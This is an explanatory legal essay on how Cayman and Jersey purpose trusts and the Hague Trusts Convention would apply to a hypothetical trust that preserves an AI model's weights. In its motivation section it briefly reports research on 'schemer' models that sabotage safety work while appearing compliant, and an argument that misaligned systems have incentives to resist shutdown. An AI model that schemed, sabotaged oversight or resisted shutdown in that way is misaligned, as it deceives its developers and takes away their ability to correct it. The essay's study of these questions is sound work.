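# Foreign recognition of purpose trusts and firewall statutes, applied to a trust for an AI model

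## Purpose trusts and the question of which country's law applies

In a trust, one person holds property that must serve another person or a stated aim. The settlor puts the property into the trust, and the trustee takes legal title to it and must use it as the trust's terms direct. An ordinary trust also has a beneficiary, who stands to gain from it and can take the trustee to court. A purpose trust has no beneficiary, and the trustee holds the property for an aim, such as the upkeep of a family chapel or, in the case followed below, the preservation of an AI model. Some countries allow purpose trusts, many do not, and quite a few have no trusts of any kind in their own law. When a purpose trust formed in one country holds assets in several others, much depends on which country's law a court applies to it.

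Suppose a grandmother transfers shares to a trust company to pay for her grandson's schooling. The trust company appears on the share register, votes the shares and collects the dividends, so it looks like the owner to outsiders. But it may not spend the money on itself beyond its fee, and if it goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot reach the shares, because the shares form a separate fund outside the company's own estate. The trust is not a legal person as a company is, so the trustee owns the property, makes the contracts and brings any lawsuits. The grandson keeps the trustee honest, because a beneficiary can demand information and accounts and can sue the trustee for breach of trust (Smith 2018, *Give the People What They Want?*).

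### Why English law wants a beneficiary

If a trust has an aim in place of the grandson, nobody holds those rights. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, a will left property to the bishop for whatever objects of benevolence and liberality he most approved of. Sir William Grant, the Master of the Rolls, refused in 1804 to uphold this as a trust, because a power to dispose of property that no court can control is ownership. Morris (2020), in *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On*, quotes the key sentence: "There must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." Lord Eldon agreed on appeal in 1805, reasoning that a court must be able to correct bad administration and order good administration, and that it can do neither if it cannot tell what the trust is for. Lawyers now call Grant's requirement the beneficiary principle.

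Charitable trusts also serve purposes, but they are exempt from the rule because the Attorney General enforces them. The International Tax Planning Association's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* treats that explanation as somewhat artificial, but it does show that the rule is meant to ensure someone can enforce the trust. The Attorney General has no role in a trust for purely private purposes, so the trust fails.

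The leading modern example is the Court of Appeal's *Re Endacott, decd.; Corpe v Endacott* (1959). Albert Endacott left the residue of his estate to the parish council of North Tawton, in Devon, to provide "some useful memorial to myself". The council argued that these words merely gave his reason for an outright gift. Lord Evershed disagreed, finding that Endacott meant to bind the council to a purpose that was not confined to charity. Upholding the gift would have gone well beyond the decided cases, so it failed. Some older cases had made exceptions, including an 1842 decision that upheld £50 a year for the upkeep of a dead man's favourite black mare. Lord Justice Harman called such cases "troublesome, anomalous and aberrant", and the court declined to add to them.

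In the case about the mare, the judge relied on the person entitled to any leftover money, who could complain if the trustee misspent it. Morris repeats the legal scholar L. McKay's objection that this person does best when the horse gets nothing. An AI trust can have the same problem if the money goes back to the developer when the purpose fails, because the developer then has a standing reason to hope that it fails.

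### Putting an enforcer in the beneficiary's place

Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, sees the beneficiary principle as a practical device for making sure that somebody watches the trustee, rather than a truth about what trusts are. The English trust scholar David Hayton had similarly argued that someone must be able to enforce a trust but need not benefit from it. On this view, a legislature can remove the need for a beneficiary by letting the settlor appoint an enforcer to watch the trustee.

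Offshore financial centres did this. According to Smith, their motive was commercial, because they had to offer something better than the trust law people had at home to persuade them to send their money far away. The Cayman Islands passed its Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law in 1997, which gave the "STAR trust" its name. The regime is now in Part VIII of the Trusts Act (2021 Revision), according to LexisNexis' practice note *Cayman Islands STAR trusts*.

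Under Part VIII of the Cayman Islands' *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020), the settlor must declare in a written instrument that the Part applies. The objects may be persons, purposes or both, and a purpose need not be charitable as long as it is lawful and not contrary to public policy. Only an enforcer, appointed under the trust's terms or by the court, has standing to enforce the trust, so a person who benefits from it cannot enforce it unless he or she is also an enforcer. The enforcer has the same rights as a beneficiary of an ordinary trust, including the right to see trust documents and to pursue property that the trustee has wrongly passed to third parties. The trustee must be, or include, a trust corporation unless the court or regulations allow otherwise. If carrying out the purpose becomes impossible, unlawful or obsolete, the trustee must ask the court to reform the trust in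 line with its general intent, unless the trust's terms already provide a solution.

Jersey reached a similar result in a slightly different way. Its *Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984* defines a trust so that it can exist for any purpose "which is not for the benefit only of the trustee". *Jersey*, a guide by the offshore law firm Mourant, adds that the enforcer must be a different person from the trustee and that the terms must provide for a replacement whenever the post is vacant. *Non charitable purpose trusts in the Channel Islands* questions why a trust should fail for lack of such a clause when the Royal Court can appoint an enforcer anyway.

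Some scholars do not accept that the result is a trust. The English trust scholar Paul Matthews holds that a trustee's duty must correspond to somebody's right in the property, and that enforcement by a person with no interest in it turns the trust into something like a contract. Morris agrees, and adds that the enforcer also needs watching, because an enforcer might do nothing or conspire with the trustee to steal the fund. He argues that appointing a second enforcer to watch the first raises the same problem again. He also cites Kelvin Low, who asks why an enforcer who is more reliable than the trustee should not be made the trustee instead.

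The practical worry seems to me weaker than the conceptual one.

Cayman law presumes that an enforcer owes a fiduciary duty to act responsibly, and the trustee or another enforcer can sue for breach. When a trust without beneficiaries has no fit and willing enforcer under a duty to act, the trustee must apply to the court within thirty days, and a trustee who knowingly fails to do so commits an offence. Criminal law treats the fund as belonging to others when the accused is the trustee or an enforcer, so neither can defend a theft charge by arguing that nobody owned the money.

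The conceptual objection carries more weight outside the trust's home jurisdiction. Smith describes the economic effect as a fund of property that nobody owns. A judge in a country without an enforcer statute may conclude that the settlor still owns the fund, or that the trustee owns it outright.

### Why anyone would set one up for an AI model

A model cannot be a beneficiary in the ordinary sense, because the law does not treat it as a person. Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are currently the property of the companies that create them, and that a contract between a human and an AI is "unenforceable at best". If a developer breaks a promise to a model, the model therefore has no legal claim.

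Some safety researchers, including Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), think this matters because they want such promises to work. In their usage, a schemer is a model that acts strategically on aims its developers did not intend, sabotaging safety work where it can while otherwise doing as asked. An early schemer has little chance of gaining significant control of the future (they set the threshold at about 1%). It can also expect more capable models to replace it, and those may not share its aims. So it might prefer a modest, reliable payment, and in return it could reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage, or report security holes it has found.

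The model has to believe it will be paid. Stastny and colleagues propose a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests, with money earmarked for that model. Most of the money would stay invested until people have tools good enough to check whether the model kept its side of the deal, which could take many years. The foundation may also have to make sure the model's weights and records survive until then. The model would then mainly have to trust the foundation rather than the developer. They concede that binding the trustees legally "might be pretty hard" and that the United States may not be the ideal place for the foundation. They also say there ought to be legal recourse if the trustees betray their mission. A purpose trust with an independent enforcer is one way to provide that recourse, and Cayman and Jersey would need no new law to allow it.

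Salib and Goldstein would go further and give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims. Their game-theoretic argument is that under present law, a company has an incentive to shut down or reprogram a misaligned system, the system has an incentive to resist, and each does best by disabling the other first. Ordinary trade changes these incentives, because each exchange benefits both sides and a fight would end the exchanges. They are much less hopeful about bare protections such as a right not to be shut down, partly because people cannot credibly promise to keep honouring them as AI systems grow more capable. A trust that merely preserves a model looks rather like one of those protections. It differs in having money set aside and a trustee with a legal duty, but that difference is real only if courts uphold the duty.

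Some supporters of making deals with AIs also have doubts. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) argues that a model risks expropriation even after the money arrives, and that it may never be able to cash out a long-term asset such as a trust fund. The post favours payments that the model can verify soon and that humans cannot take back. A purpose trust that pays a hosting bill avoids the cashing-out problem, since the model never needs to hold the money. But the trust is still a long-term promise, and any court that might have jurisdiction over the fund could disrupt it in the meantime.

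At least one AI company already uses a trust of roughly this kind. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a purpose trust under Delaware law whose trustees hold a special class of shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and choose some of its directors. That trust was set up to govern a company, not to keep a promise to a model. Crawford thinks that contemporary law most likely already permits trusts for the perpetual maintenance of AI companions. She would impose time limits, caps on the resources these trusts can tie up and stricter duties for trustees, because purpose trusts displace people with enforceable rights and leave trustees with a great deal of discretion.

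### A US$100 million example

Suppose a developer incorporated in Delaware and run from California puts US$100 million into a Cayman purpose trust under Part VIII. The trust's purpose is to preserve the weights of one model (the numbers that training produced, which the model needs to run) and to pay for running it. The trustee is a Cayman trust corporation. The deed chooses Cayman law and names an enforcer independent of the developer.

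| Asset | Location | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Securities account | Switzerland | US$40 million |
| Servers, with a copy of the weights on them | Germany | US$30 million |
| Shares in a data-centre company | Saudi Arabia | US$15 million |
| Cash | Cayman Islands | US$15 million |

Only 15% of the trust's assets by value are in the country whose law the settlor chose in the deed. The servers matter more than their price suggests because they hold the model that the trust exists to preserve.

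### Four questions that a choice of law does not settle together

Suppose that new owners buy the developer, want the money back, and argue that a trust for an AI model is void. The deed has a clause choosing Cayman law, which allows the trust, but this answers only one of the four questions in the dispute.

Someone first has to find a court willing to hear the case. Each country sets its own tests for which cases its courts can hear, and these need not depend on the law that governs the trust. Under Jersey's statute, the Royal Court can hear a dispute about any Jersey trust. It can also hear one about a foreign trust if a trustee lives in Jersey or if any of the trust property is located or administered there. A Jersey judge can therefore decide a case about a Cayman trust because of a single bank account. In the example, the new owners might try California, where the developer is managed,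 or Germany, where the servers are. The court that takes the case is called the forum, and it starts from its own rules.

The forum uses those rules to determine which law governs the trust's validity and the trustee's duties. Under section 89 of the Cayman Islands statute, a Cayman judge must treat an express choice of Cayman law as conclusive, whatever the other circumstances, but a judge elsewhere need not. The Hague Convention of 1 July 1985 on the Law Applicable to Trusts and on their Recognition (the Convention) supplies common rules on this point for countries that have joined it; other countries use their own. If the deed had chosen no law, the answer would be much less clear, even to a judge who knows trusts well. Jersey's fallback test is which law has the closest connection to the trust, with particular regard to where the settlor wanted the trust administered, where the assets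 are, where the trustee does business, and where the trustee is to carry out the objects. The trustee and the administration point to Cayman, but most of the assets do not, and the model runs in Germany.

A trust can be valid and still be empty if the settlor never owned the asset or failed to transfer it. The law of the asset's location (*lex situs*) usually decides who gains title. Under section 90 of the Cayman Islands statute, Cayman law governs questions about the trust, but a proviso preserves foreign law on whether the settlor owned the property and on the general formalities for transferring it. If the developer had only leased the German servers, no clause in the Cayman deed could put them into the trust. The proviso also preserves the law of a company's place of incorporation on the company's capacity, so a Cayman judge may have to consult Delaware law to decide whether the developer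 had the power to make the transfer. Title to the weights is a separate question, because owning a server does not mean owning the information stored on it.

If the new owners sue in California and win, they cannot use the judgment to take money in Cayman until a Cayman court agrees to enforce it. Section 93 of the Cayman Islands statute bars recognition to the extent that the judgment conflicts with certain protections the statute gives to Cayman trusts. Jersey's Article 9(4) has the same aim, and lawyers call such provisions firewall statutes. But the Cayman statute binds only Cayman courts. If the trustee wins in Cayman and takes that judgment to Germany to protect the servers, a German court will apply German rules on foreign judgments. Recognising a judgment and recognising a trust are separate decisions under different rules, so the German court might refuse to enforce the Cayman judgment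 but still accept that the trust exists.

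## Does the Hague Trusts Convention cover the trust?

The Convention gives judges in the countries that have joined it rules on which law governs a trust and what effects a foreign trust must have once they recognise it. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) concluded it in 1985, and it took effect in 1992. Alfred von Overbeck, the Swiss rapporteur, wrote the official Explanatory Report, reprinted in the Luxembourg Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2000). He stresses that the Convention was not meant to bring trusts into the domestic law of countries without them. The delegates also unanimously dropped a draft article on recognising foreign judgments. So the Convention may help the AI trust's trustee persuade a Swiss judge that Cayman law applies and that the trust exists, but it will not help to enforce a Cayman judgment in Zurich.

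Judges in countries without trusts needed rules of this kind because their own law had none. *Purpose, content and implementation of the Hague Convention on Trusts* (Thévenoz, 2003) gives the example of *Harrison v. Schweizerische Kreditanstalt* (1971). An American had set up a trust without choosing a law for it. Swiss rules pointed to Swiss law, which had no trusts, so the Federal Tribunal rebuilt the arrangement out of contracts and gifts to the people he wanted to benefit. That approach depended on having people to receive the gifts, so a court would find it much harder to do the same for a trust whose only object is to keep a model running.

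### What Article 2 requires

Article 2, as printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on the Law applicable to Trusts and on their Recognition* (1992), covers assets that a settlor has placed under a trustee's control for a beneficiary "or for a specified purpose". It then lists three characteristics:

- The assets form a separate fund and are not part of the trustee's own estate.
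- Title stands in the name of the trustee, or of someone else on the trustee's behalf.
- The trustee has the power and the duty to manage the assets as the trust's terms and the law require, and is accountable for doing so.

The settlor can be a company, and may keep some powers without necessarily destroying the trust.

The list does not mention equitable ownership. English lawyers often describe a trust as split ownership, in which the trustee has legal title and the beneficiary has equitable ownership, a second property right developed by the courts of equity. A purpose trust has no beneficiary to hold that second right, so it would fall outside the Convention if split ownership were required. HCCH's *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026) confirms that the Convention does not require split ownership and instead requires the trust assets to be separate from the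 trustee's personal assets. The Luxembourg government made the same point in 2000, noting that Scots trusts are accepted as trusts even though Scots law does not split ownership.

The Note repeats von Overbeck's distinction between institutions that are structurally like a trust, which the Convention covers, and those that are only functionally like one, which it does not. An Austrian private foundation can hold assets for a purpose for decades, but the Convention does not cover it because the foundation is a legal person that owns the assets itself, with no trustee holding title. The Note places every institution that owns its assets as a legal person outside Article 2 and says that other foundations must be assessed case by case.

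The legal form a developer chooses for its promise to a model affects whether the Convention applies. Stastny and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a "foundation" with trustees. If the developer's lawyers took the word literally and registered a foundation with legal personality, the Convention would not apply to it, and its standing abroad would depend on each country's rules for foreign legal persons. Those rules may be quite favorable, but a trustee could not rely on the Convention's guarantees.

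According to the Note, the Convention also does not cover a contractual arrangement that binds only the people who signed it, because such an arrangement cannot keep the assets away from the trustee's creditors. Paul Matthews views a trust with an enforcer as really something like a contract. If a Swiss judge agreed with him, the new owners could argue that Article 2 does not cover the Cayman trust. But Cayman law separates the fund from the trustee's own property as against everybody, however the enforcer's rights are classified, and the Note treats that separation as essential.

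### Does the purpose have to be charitable?

The main text of the Note describes trusts as serving a beneficiary or a "pre-determined purpose". It does not specify which purposes count, although the AI trust depends on this.

An annex that surveys trust-like institutions in 42 countries, and marks whether each may meet Article 2, comes closer. Bahrain's 2016 trust decree allows trusts for any valid "Charitable or Non-Charitable Purpose", and the annex marks the Bahraini trust "Yes". This is encouraging but weak evidence. The annex bases its answer on the decree's list of three characteristics, copied almost word for word from the Convention, and not on the purpose clause. HCCH staff researched the entry themselves because Bahrain is not a member, and the annex states that none of its answers is conclusive.

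Von Overbeck's report is less helpful to the trustee. He explains that the delegates added the words about a specified purpose mainly with charitable trusts in mind. He treats the relationship between trustee and beneficiaries as the essence of a trust. He says the word "accountable" expresses the rights that beneficiaries can enforce in court and the supervision that courts in common-law countries exercise over trustees. The new owners' lawyers would surely quote all of this.

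Still, the better reading is that Article 2 covers a non-charitable purpose trust with an enforcer. "Mainly" does not mean "only", and the text does not limit purposes to charitable ones. The delegates also preferred not to exclude particular kinds of trust. When the Bank for International Settlements, which represents central banks, asked them to exclude business trusts and trusts that secure debts, they refused and relied on the Convention's other safeguards. The argument from accountability would also exclude charitable trusts, which have no beneficiary who can sue either, yet everyone agrees that the Convention covers them. If a trustee can be accountable to an Attorney General, it is hard to see why a trustee cannot be accountable to an enforcer who has a beneficiary's powers by statute.

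Timing weakens the historical argument further. The delegates settled the text in October 1984, thirteen years before Cayman passed its purpose trust law, so they had little reason to discuss a trust of this type. A purpose trust that nobody could enforce would have a much weaker case for coverage, because its trustee would not be accountable in any useful sense.

### Written proof and the transfer of assets

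Article 3 limits the Convention to trusts "created voluntarily and evidenced in writing". The AI trust meets this test because Part VIII of the Cayman statute requires a written instrument. The Convention requires less than that, and according to von Overbeck, a trustee's written record of the settlor's oral statement would be enough.

The Convention does not cover trusts imposed by a court unless the country asked to recognize the trust has opted to include them, as the United Kingdom did. According to von Overbeck's report, a court's changes to a trust should not take away its voluntary character, so this exclusion should not apply if a Cayman court one day has to reform the trust, for instance because the model can no longer run on any available hardware.

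Article 4 causes more difficulty because it excludes from the Convention "preliminary issues" about the validity of the acts that transfer assets to the trustee. The delegates compared the transfer to a launcher and the trust to a rocket. If the transfer fails under the law that applies to it, the trust does not come into existence.

The developer cannot avoid Article 4 by declaring itself trustee of its own servers instead of transferring them. The delegates agreed unanimously that the exclusion covers such declarations. Their general view was that the Convention should not govern a person's general legal capacity either. In *Akers v Samba* (2017), a dispute about shares in Saudi banks, the UK Supreme Court considered how Article 4 relates to recognition under Article 11.

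### Which law the Convention selects

Under Article 6, the law that the settlor chose governs the trust. The deed can state the choice, or a court can infer it from the written terms. The chosen law needs no connection with the trust, so Article 6 allows a choice of Cayman law even though few of this trust's assets are in Cayman. Greece proposed letting courts disregard a choice with no real link to the trust, but the delegates rejected this by a clear majority, partly because they expected to deal with abusive choices in what became Article 13.

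A choice of law fails if the chosen law does not provide for trusts, or for "the category of trust involved". If the developer's lawyers had chosen English law, their choice would fail, because *Re Endacott* shows that English law does not generally allow non-charitable purpose trusts. Under Article 7, the court would then apply the law with which the trust is most closely connected. Article 7 lists the same four factors as Jersey's fallback test, including the place of administration and the trust's objects.

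The order of those factors is a compromise. Delegates from civil-law countries, whose legal systems descend from Roman law and mostly lack trusts, wanted a ranking. Delegates from common-law countries wanted judges to weigh all the factors together. The final text has no formal ranking, but von Overbeck finds an implicit one in the order of the list. The delegates moved the trust's objects from first place in the draft to last. That helps the AI trust, because the strongest argument for applying German law, that the model runs in Germany, falls under this last factor.

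Von Overbeck also expected judges to lean towards a law that provides for the type of trust in question. If a judge still chose German law, the Convention would not apply, because Article 5 excludes cases where the selected law does not provide for trusts or for that category of trust. The judge would then have to fall back on the forum's own rules, much as the Swiss court did in *Harrison*.

Under Article 8, the law selected by the Convention governs the trust's validity, interpretation, effects and administration. Cayman law would therefore determine how long the trust can last, whether anyone can change or end it, how the trustee may invest, and how it must account. Article 8's list of examples includes the relationship between trustees and beneficiaries but leaves out enforcers. That omission should not matter, since the list is not exhaustive and an enforcer's powers are plainly part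 of how the trust works.

Article 9 allows a different law to govern a separable part of the trust, most often its administration. It would be a mistake for a developer to put the servers under German law and everything else under Cayman law in the hope of pleasing German officials. German law does not have the category of trust, so the choice would fail for the servers, and von Overbeck admits that the Convention is unclear about what happens next. The servers might come back under the law that governs the trust's validity, or a court might apply Article 7 to them separately, arrive at German law, and find that the Convention no longer covers them. A single choice of law for the whole trust avoids the problem, because a court may not then use Article 7 to split pieces off.

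### What recognition guarantees

Article 11 provides that a trust created in accordance with the selected law "shall be recognized as a trust". Thévenoz emphasizes the words "as a trust". A judge should not convert the trust into the nearest domestic equivalent, as the Federal Tribunal did in Harrison, because the substitute would probably work quite differently.

Recognition means, at a minimum, that the trust property is a separate fund and that the trustee can sue, be sued, and act before a notary or other official as trustee. Greece proposed removing the separate fund from this minimum, arguing that it should depend on the governing law, but a large majority rejected the proposal.

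Further effects follow only so far as the governing law provides for them. Where it does, the trustee's personal creditors cannot reach the trust assets, and the assets stay out of the trustee's estate if it becomes insolvent. If the trustee is an individual, they also stay out of his or her matrimonial property and inheritance. If the trustee mixes trust assets with its own or wrongly disposes of them, they can be recovered. For the AI trust, the protection against insolvency matters most. If the Cayman trust company failed, its creditors should not be able to take the US$40 million in the Swiss account. These provisions do not deal with the developer's creditors, who may have much better arguments.

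Because the further effects depend on the governing law, a trust cannot gain protection abroad that it lacks at home. Thévenoz illustrates this with a Swiss bankruptcy case from before Switzerland joined the Convention. The financier W.K. Rey had put shares in two holding companies into a Guernsey trust to keep them from his creditors, but kept control of the whole group. The Zurich district court accepted that Guernsey law applied and held that the trust was a sham under that law, although it could have dismissed the trust as contrary to Swiss public policy. A developer that kept directing every decision of its Cayman trustee would risk a similar ruling.

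If the trustee wrongly sells the securities in the Swiss account and pays the proceeds to itself, Cayman law determines whether the trust can recover its property. But the forum's own choice-of-law rules determine which law governs the rights and duties of any third party that holds the property. This exception for third parties grew out of a proposal by the Bank for International Settlements, which wanted to protect banks in countries without trusts from liability under foreign trust law.

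It is also unclear who could bring the claim in Switzerland. Cayman law lets the enforcer bring it. Article 11 guarantees that the trustee can sue, but a trustee that has stolen the money will not sue itself, and the text does not mention enforcers. Von Overbeck describes this kind of recovery as a right that the law gives to beneficiaries. The enforcer would have to argue that Article 11's list of further effects is open-ended, as the words "in particular" suggest, and that Cayman law gives the enforcer this right. That argument seems sound, but a careful deed would also make it easy to replace the trustee quickly, so that a new one could sue under Article 11's express guarantee.

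Article 12 lets a trustee register an asset as trustee, or in some other way that discloses the trust, unless the law of the place of registration prohibits this or is inconsistent with it. The rule extends to private registers with a public function, including a company's register of shareholders. It would help if the trustee bought shares in a Swiss data-centre company, for example, but it does not help with the shares in Saudi Arabia, which has not joined the Convention. To help officials handle an unfamiliar kind of holder, Luxembourg's ratification bill proposed treating the trustee of assets in Luxembourg as an owner, while keeping those assets apart from the trustee's personal property.

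These guarantees are a minimum, and Article 14 allows a country to apply rules more favourable to trusts, even in cases the Convention does not cover. If a judge decided that a "specified purpose" must be charitable, a more favourable national rule could still allow the AI trust to be recognised. However, Articles 13, 15, 16 and 18 allow courts to refuse or limit recognition of a trust that meets every requirement discussed so far.

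### Which countries have joined

HCCH's January 2025 report, *1985 Trusts Convention*, lists 14 jurisdictions in which the Convention was in force: Australia, Canada, China (for Hong Kong only), Cyprus, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Malta, Monaco, the Netherlands, Panama, San Marino, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Canada's membership does not extend to Quebec, but Quebec and a few countries that never joined have similar rules of their own. According to HCCH, China notified the Dutch government, which keeps the official records, that the Convention would continue to apply in Hong Kong after the handover on 1 July 1997.

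Signing the Convention does not bind a state until it ratifies. France signed in 1991 but has not ratified, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the law applicable to trusts and on their recognition* shows. The United States signed in 1988 and has not ratified either.

The United Kingdom's ratification of the Convention covered Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands, Gibraltar, the Isle of Man, the Falkland Islands, and Saint Helena and its dependencies. It also covered the British Antarctic Territory, South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands, and the military bases on Cyprus, all of which have little or no trust industry. The United Kingdom extended the Convention to Hong Kong in 1990 and to Montserrat and Jersey in 1991. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office does not list the Cayman Islands among the territories covered.

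Switzerland, where the securities account is held, is therefore the only relevant jurisdiction in the example that has to apply the Convention. Germany, where the servers are, does not have to apply it.

### Does a trust under Cayman law still qualify?

The Convention covers the trust unless the country where the trustee seeks recognition has made a particular reservation. Article 6 lets the settlor choose the law of a country that has not joined, and Article 11 requires recognition of any trust created under the law that applies under the Convention. A Swiss court can therefore be required to recognize a Cayman trust even though the Convention does not bind Cayman courts.

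The delegates argued at some length about whether to limit recognition to trusts under the law of a participating country, an option in an earlier draft. Supporters of the limit thought that judges should not have to deal with trusts from anywhere in the world, and that common-law countries would have more reason to join if joining benefited their trusts. Opponents replied that the test would often fail, because a settlor could choose the law of a participating country for a trust that really belonged elsewhere. The universal approach, which had no such limit, won with a three-fifths majority. To keep the losing side's support, the delegates then unanimously accepted Article 21, which lets a country reserve the right to apply the recognition chapter only to trusts whose validity is governed by the law of a participating country.

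In a country with that reservation, a judge would still use Articles 6 to 9 to choose the law, and could conclude that Cayman law governs and that the trust is valid. But the Convention would not require the judge to give the trust the effects in Article 11. The trustee might reply that Cayman is a British territory and that the United Kingdom has joined the Convention. That argument is doubtful because the United Kingdom chose which territories to include and left Cayman out.

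Few countries seem to have made the reservation. Thévenoz reported in 2003 that none of the seven participants at that time had done so. They cannot simply add it later, because Article 26 allows reservations only when a country signs or joins, or when it declares which of its territories the Convention covers. The 2017 status table in HCCH's *Convention of 1 July 1985 on the Law Applicable to Trusts* lists no such reservation for Cyprus, Liechtenstein or Luxembourg, which joined later. Before Switzerland ratified the Convention, Thévenoz advised it not to make the reservation, because Swiss judges needed rules for trusts whatever law governed them. The trustee should still check the Swiss entry in the official table.

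If a reservation prevented recognition, the trustee might be able to avoid it by changing the governing law. Under Article 10, the law that governs the trust's validity determines whether another law can replace it. Von Overbeck thinks the relevant law under Article 21 is the one that governs the trust when someone asks for recognition, and that a trustee with the necessary power could switch to a participating country's law to avoid the reservation. Jersey would be an obvious choice, since its law allows purpose trusts with an enforcer and the Convention extends to it.

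## When a Convention country may refuse recognition

If the Convention covers the AI trust and Cayman law governs it, a Swiss judge must normally recognise it. Four articles limit that duty. Article 13 lets a court refuse a trust that has closer ties to countries without such trusts than to countries with them. Articles 15 and 16 preserve certain rules that a settlor cannot avoid by choosing another law. Article 18 is a general exception for public policy.

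### What Article 13 allows

Article 13 begins "No State shall be bound to recognize a trust", so a court may refuse but does not have to. Argentina, Egypt, France, Greece and Spain had wanted refusal to be mandatory. According to von Overbeck's report, which the Chambre des Députés reprinted, these countries were willing to recognise foreign trusts but wanted protection in return, especially against fraudulent ones. The English delegation replied with the example of a Frenchman who owns a French company, moves to England, marries an Englishwoman and leaves the shares in trust for her and their children. The five countries' proposal would have forced an English judge to ignore that trust. The five countries agreed to make refusal optional but still narrowly lost the vote, and the conference accepted a more flexible text from its president.

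A court looks at the trust's "significant elements". The Convention does not define them, but von Overbeck mentions the nationality or habitual residence of the people involved and the location of the assets. The president's draft referred to "all" the elements, and some delegates wanted to keep that word. Others objected that a settlor could then defeat Article 13 by opening one bank account in a country with trusts. The final text omits "all", so the AI trust's US$15 million in Cayman does not by itself rule out Article 13.

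The court must ignore the chosen law, the place of administration and the trustee's habitual residence. A settlor can arrange all three without moving any assets or people.

The remaining elements must have closer ties to countries that lack trusts altogether, or that lack "the category of trust involved". The article refers to "States" in the plural, so a judge can add up connections to several countries even if none of them dominates. England has trusts but does not generally allow non-charitable purpose trusts, so a connection to England would also count against the AI trust, and moving the securities account from Zurich to London would not help.

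Article 13 does not specify the date on which a court should assess the connections. An earlier draft used the date of the trust's creation, but the delegates deleted that reference without discussion. Von Overbeck thinks the date of recognition fits the article's purpose better, though he accepts that the text gives judges some freedom. A trustee who moved the servers out of Germany before any dispute began might therefore strengthen its position.

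### Counting the connections

This is how the elements of the AI trust divide, treating Saudi Arabia as a country without such trusts:

| Element | Place | Treatment under Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing law | Cayman Islands | Ignored |
| Administration | Cayman Islands | Ignored |
| Trustee's residence | Cayman Islands | Ignored |
| Developer | Delaware and California | Favours recognition, at least for Delaware |
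| Securities account, US$40 million | Switzerland | Favours refusal |
| Servers, US$30 million, and the running of the model | Germany | Favours refusal |
| Company shares, US$15 million | Saudi Arabia | Favours refusal |
| Cash, US$15 million | Cayman Islands | Favours recognition |

The count excludes most of the trust's links to Cayman, and 85% of the assets by value are in countries whose connection to the trust supports refusal. The developer's state of incorporation weighs against refusal because it has this category of trust, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law.

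A purpose trust has no beneficiaries whose nationality or home could count, so the settlor's home probably matters more than it would in a family trust. The enforcer's home could also count, because Article 13 excludes the trustee's residence from consideration but does not mention enforcers. On a literal reading, an enforcer living in Jersey would help the trust, although a judge might dismiss that as one more connection the settlor chose for convenience.

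The Swiss connection is also weaker than the US$40 million makes it appear. Some delegates opposed a test based on where most of the assets are, because securities are hard to locate in modern business. A Zurich account may hold shares in American companies through a chain of custodians. The German servers are physical objects, so their location is clear.

A judge could reasonably decide either way, but recognition seems the better result. Von Overbeck expected courts to use Article 13 mainly when they thought someone had abusively removed a situation from the court's own law. A Delaware company that sets up a purpose trust in Cayman has not abusively removed the situation from Swiss law, and it could have set up a purpose trust in Delaware.

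The trust would be much more vulnerable if the developer were German. The settlor and the servers would be in Germany, the model would be run there, and the only connection to a country with purpose trusts would be the cash in Cayman. A judge could fairly describe this as a German company using Cayman paperwork to do something in Germany that German law does not provide for. A German court would not apply Article 13, because Germany has not joined the Convention. But a Zurich judge could refuse recognition because of the trust's connections to Germany, since von Overbeck notes that a court in a country without trusts might refuse out of solidarity with another country without them.

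Refusal would also leave open who owns the assets. During the debate on compulsory refusal, delegates asked whether a judge who refused recognition should treat the trustee as owning the property for itself. If a Zurich court treated the trust company that way, the company's own creditors could claim the US$40 million. If the court decided instead that the developer had never parted with the money, the developer's new owners would get what they wanted.

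### British, Italian and Swiss approaches

Thévenoz calls Article 13 "a powerful and dangerous provision". He argues that a country has no legitimate reason to refuse a trust that satisfies its public policy and all its mandatory rules. He also objects that settlors cannot plan if judges decide case by case, years later, whether to use the article. He thinks the legislature should settle the matter in advance.

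The United Kingdom left Article 13 out of the schedule to the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, which gives the Convention the force of law there.

Italy ratified the Convention with Article 13 in place, and its courts then faced trusts whose only foreign element was the chosen law. For example, an Italian might put a house in Milan into trust for children living nearby and choose English law. This looks like exactly what the five countries had feared, since people can use trusts for domestic affairs in a country whose own law has none. Von Overbeck's report supports the critics, explaining that Article 13 allows a judge in such a country to refuse a trust because the situation is purely internal. But Thévenoz reported in 2003 that Italian courts had taken a very liberal approach to these trusts, and that nobody had shown any harm from leaving Article 13 unused, either in Italy or in the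 Netherlands, which followed the same course in 1995.

The AI trust has foreign elements throughout, which makes it an easier case than the house in Milan. But its lack of beneficiaries is an added difficulty, and a court that accepts foreign-law trusts for families might not accept one for a piece of software.

Thévenoz drafted an amendment to Switzerland's Private International Law Act that would prevent Swiss courts and administrative agencies from applying Article 13. The trustee's lawyers should first check whether the current Act contains such a rule. If it does, the number of connections does not matter in Zurich, although it could still matter in another Convention country.

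### Mandatory rules of other laws

Trusts can conflict with rules from other areas of law. Suppose the developer's founder put her own money into the AI trust and then died, leaving two children. Some countries guarantee children a share of a parent's estate that the parent cannot take away by will or trust. The judge would first use the forum's choice-of-law rules to find out which country's law governs the inheritance. If that law guarantees the children a share, Article 15 allows the judge to protect that share even though Cayman law governs the trust.

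The article applies only to mandatory rules, meaning rules that people cannot avoid by their own choice. As printed in the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, it lists six subjects:

- the protection of minors and people without legal capacity
- the effects of marriage on the spouses and their property
- inheritance rights
- the transfer of title and security interests in property
- the protection of creditors in insolvency
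- the protection of other third parties who act in good faith

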